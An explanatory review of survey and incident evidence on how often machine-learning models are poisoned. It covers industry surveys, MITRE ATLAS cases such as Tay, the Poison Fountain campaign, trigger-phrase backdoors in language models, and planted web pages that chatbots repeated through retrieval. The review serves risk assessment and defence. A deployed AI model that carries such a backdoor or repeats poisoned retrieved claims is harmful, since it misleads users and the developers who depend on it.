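Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. The interviewers showed them a list of attacks on machine learning and asked which would hurt the organisation most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and four chose backdoored models. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems.

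Siva Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, asked organisations about possible damage rather than past attacks. They suspect that many respondents named poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. Only five of the organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The sample leaned towards finance, healthcare and other security-sensitive fields and included no startups.

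Two years later, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but most of their descriptions were not of attacks on machine learning:

- Nine gave no usable details.
- Six described data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning.
- Four described other security problems, such as botnets.
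- Three described inputs that fooled a trained model.
- Two described poisoning.

One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. These insiders corrupted the labelling, so this was not clean-label poisoning.

Some participants could not tell an attack from a fault. Two of the three reports of fooled models concerned image recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the people who reported the errors doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Another participant had seen a model get worse because one family of malware was over-represented in its training data, and blamed a badly configured filter.

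Nobody in the survey described a clean-label perturbation. Even in a random sample of 139 people, zero reports would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%, counting only attacks that people notice. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through personal contacts and online communities. One of those communities was for a toolkit that tests models against attacks, so the participants probably cared more about security than most practitioners. One person refused to take part because of confidentiality.

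The survey also gives a reason not to treat concern as evidence of a threat. It included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some were very concerned about it.

### Whether research matches practice

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions in published attacks with the way companies work. It reports a survey of 271 practitioners, conducted between April and July 2023, in which 201 answered every question. Most (71.6%) said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public. But an attacker can also alter data at its source. Among those who said third parties had no access, only 47.1% used no data from public sources, and 10% took more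 than three quarters of their data from such sources.

The table compares how much data attackers alter in published experiments with how much practitioners take from public sources. Another 20.7% of practitioners did not answer. The last two figures are rough upper limits because the answer options did not match the ranges.

| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this much | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Practitioners who take this much from public sources |
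|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | – | under 30.3% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. This criticism is fair for experiments that alter 10–30% of the data, since an outsider could rarely change that much. It applies less to attacks that need only a few hundred samples, which could in principle affect anyone who trains on public data. Of the practitioners surveyed, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, so an attacker could poison the original model's training data instead of theirs.

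The sample leaned towards Europe and English speakers, and the answers cover only the routes of attack that practitioners knew about. The researchers also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers averaged 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. Random answers would look much the same, and the researchers did not use the question.

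Newer surveys add little on how often poisoning happens. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Those with a background in security were more worried about attacks on machine learning, but the sample is too small to show how common that worry is, let alone how common the attacks are. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to work out what companies should record about attacks on AI agents. They cite relatively few documented incidents and did not try to estimate a rate. The security company Vectra AI reports in *Data poisoning* that none of the surveys and analyst reports it checked gave a figure for how often data poisoning occurs.

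### Cases of altered training data

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that includes both real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. Its best-known poisoning case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and trained on its conversations with Twitter users. According to the ATLAS text on PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the catalogue, users coordinated to send Tay racist and offensive messages, partly through a "repeat after me" command. Tay then used similar language unprompted with other people, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. Only the unprompted messages are evidence of learning, because Tay could repeat a message on command without learning from it. This is the clearest public case of outsiders changing a deployed model through its training data, though the attackers made no effort to hide what they were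 doing.

Another ATLAS case resembles NIST's example of the shared malware database. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning* describes how someone had, within a short time, submitted many near-identical samples to a popular virus-sharing platform, which is a source of training data. ATLAS classes this as an incident, but the summary identifies no model that made worse predictions as a result. The surge in submissions was also conspicuous, unlike a handful of slightly altered files.

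Nisos, another security company, lists attacks on Gmail's spam filter among real examples of poisoning, but this mention does not show how much the filter's accuracy fell. ATLAS also includes the purchase of expired web domains to replace pictures in large datasets. PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* marks this ATLAS case as an exercise because researchers had demonstrated the attack and no criminal is known to have used it.

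Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, openly aims to damage AI models. It supplies links to poisoned text and asks website owners to hide them on their pages so that AI companies' data-collecting programs follow them. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the text is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, cites a report in The Register that five people are involved, some of whom work for major US AI companies. Nobody has shown that a company trained on the material or that any model got worse.

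According to Red Hot Cyber, the campaign's supporters cite the finding that about 250 documents can poison a language model. But that finding concerned a backdoor with a trigger phrase. The damage from buggy code without a trigger should depend much more on its share of the data. Companies can also test code automatically before training on it, which is harder with ordinary prose.

Artists who use Glaze or Nightshade are probably the largest known source of deliberately perturbed pictures online. The search found no reliable figures for how many artists use these tools. Download counts would not show how many protected pictures a company has trained on or whether it removed the noise first. No developer appears to have reported that either tool damaged a production image generator.

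### Cases of altered sources at answer time

Many chatbots and search engines look up web pages when a user asks a question, and the model writes its answer from those pages. A false page can then lead to a false answer without any change to the model's weights. This is poisoned retrieval, and news reports often confuse it with poisoned training.

In August 2026, AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* described a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses and practises poisoning. Members had falsely posted that Donald Trump died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after the vice president bit him. For some time, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI summary that repeated the claim that he had died of rabies. This shows only that the search engine had found the posts and the model had relied on them, not that the model had "absorbed" the claim, as AdNews writes. The summary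 has apparently since been corrected. A developer could still collect the same posts for training later, but there is no evidence that any model has learned the claim.

The security specialist Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and other chatbots were repeating it. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots very likely retrieved the page rather than learned it in training, because a developer would normally need far longer to collect a new page, train a model on it and release the model.

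If the model can be used without web access, it is easy to check which kind of poisoning has occurred. If the false answer disappears when search is off, the model was relying on retrieved pages. If it persists, and the claim appears nowhere in the conversation, the model has probably learned it.

### Cases of altered model files

Trend Micro, a security company, submitted a case to ATLAS that it calls a "real-world data poisoning attack" on a model in cloud storage. Its researchers found more than 8,000 exposed registries, which are online stores for packaged software, and 70% of them let outsiders write to them. They counted 1,453 AI models that attackers could have exploited, but this count is not evidence that anyone had altered those models. The term "data poisoning" is misleading here, because someone with write access can change the finished model directly, without influencing its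 training.

In the talk *MITRE ATLAS*, Liaghati (2025) gave examples of recent malicious attacks, including some on the systems that host AI rather than on the models themselves. Ordinary access controls and checks on stored files protect against attacks on hosting systems, but they would not protect a company that had trained on poisoned pictures, because the altered model would be the company's own genuine file.

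### How much the lack of confirmed cases proves

A successful targeted attack leaves overall accuracy almost unchanged and produces one wrong prediction, which looks like any other mistake. To confirm that poisoning caused the mistake, an investigator would need the training data, a way to find the altered samples, and usually a second model trained without them. Standard influence estimates often fail to find those samples. Many companies also did not train their model from scratch and do not have all its training data.

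Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires companies to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, and that these logs may expire before anyone recognises a gradual attack. Poisoned data can also remain in a dataset for much longer than six months before a developer trains on it, since developers sometimes use datasets that are years old.

Companies that find an attack have little reason to publish it, because publication could embarrass them and help other attackers. MITRE tried to reduce this problem in 2024 with a scheme in which trusted members share anonymised incidents (MITRE, 2024). Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, found that public collections of incidents depend largely on news coverage. The largest, run by the OECD, had more than 16,600 entries by July 2026, but these include accidents and ethical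 problems with no attacker. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, combined earlier reports with new ones and found only 32 security incidents. They note that previously published reports left out crucial information about the company and its AI system, which made it hard to investigate the attackers' motives.

The lack of public reports is only limited evidence about how many attacks have occurred. Nobody has measured how often victims notice or disclose attacks, but suppose that they notice 5% and disclose 10% of those, so that 0.5% of attacks become public. If there had been 100 attacks, the chance of no public report would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If there had been 1,000, it would be about 0.7%. On these assumptions, the lack of reports would be strong evidence against 1,000 attacks but only weak evidence against 100.

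### Overstated or underdetected

Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies have little to fear from poisoning. They rate it unrealistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model, and impractical when the attacker knows everything, because such an attacker could do harm more easily in other ways. They searched ATLAS and the research literature for real cases and found no poisoning by attackers with limited knowledge. However, they excluded cases that relied only on human effort, including Tay, and they used their own judgement to estimate how likely attacks are.

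They also compare the cost of attacks with the cost of defending against them. If a defence stops attacks but lowers accuracy by z, and every error costs the same, it pays for itself only if

z < A · p

where A is the accuracy of the undefended model and p is the share of predictions that are attacks. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of predictions, the defence may lower accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points, even before the extra cost of training. A targeted poisoner might attack only one prediction in a million, which would make almost any defence too expensive. But if that one error cost 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the limit would again be about 0.94 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and they confine their conclusion to the average company.

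To guard against poisoning, they advise attaching a digital signature to each sample and its label, which reveals any later change. They acknowledge that an attacker can still alter a picture before anyone labels it, as a clean-label attacker does. They also argue that an attacker who has to change a lot of data would do better to put the effort into something else. This argument is weaker for models trained on web text, where a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple backdoor.

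Other researchers think the danger is that attacks go undetected. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists attacks on a model's integrity among the incidents with no clear way to detect the attack, identify the attacker or repair the damage. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, stresses that almost anyone can publish text that ends up in training data. Vasilios Mavroudis, who worked on the 250-document study, told Fortune (2025) that defenders should stop relying on the size of their datasets for protection. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, December 2026) similarly warns businesses that a few hundred files can easily escape notice in a large and varied training set. These arguments establish that an attack could go unnoticed, but none of the sources gives evidence that one has.

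Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software suppliers, which are cheaper and more reliable than attacks optimised against a particular model. They still recommend preparing for such optimised attacks, because the damage could be severe and AI agents can now act on a wrong decision without waiting for a person. Attackers' preference is a good reason to expect few gradient-matching attacks on ordinary companies, but a weaker reason to dismiss planted web text, which takes little skill to write and which Poison Fountain's supporters are already distributing.
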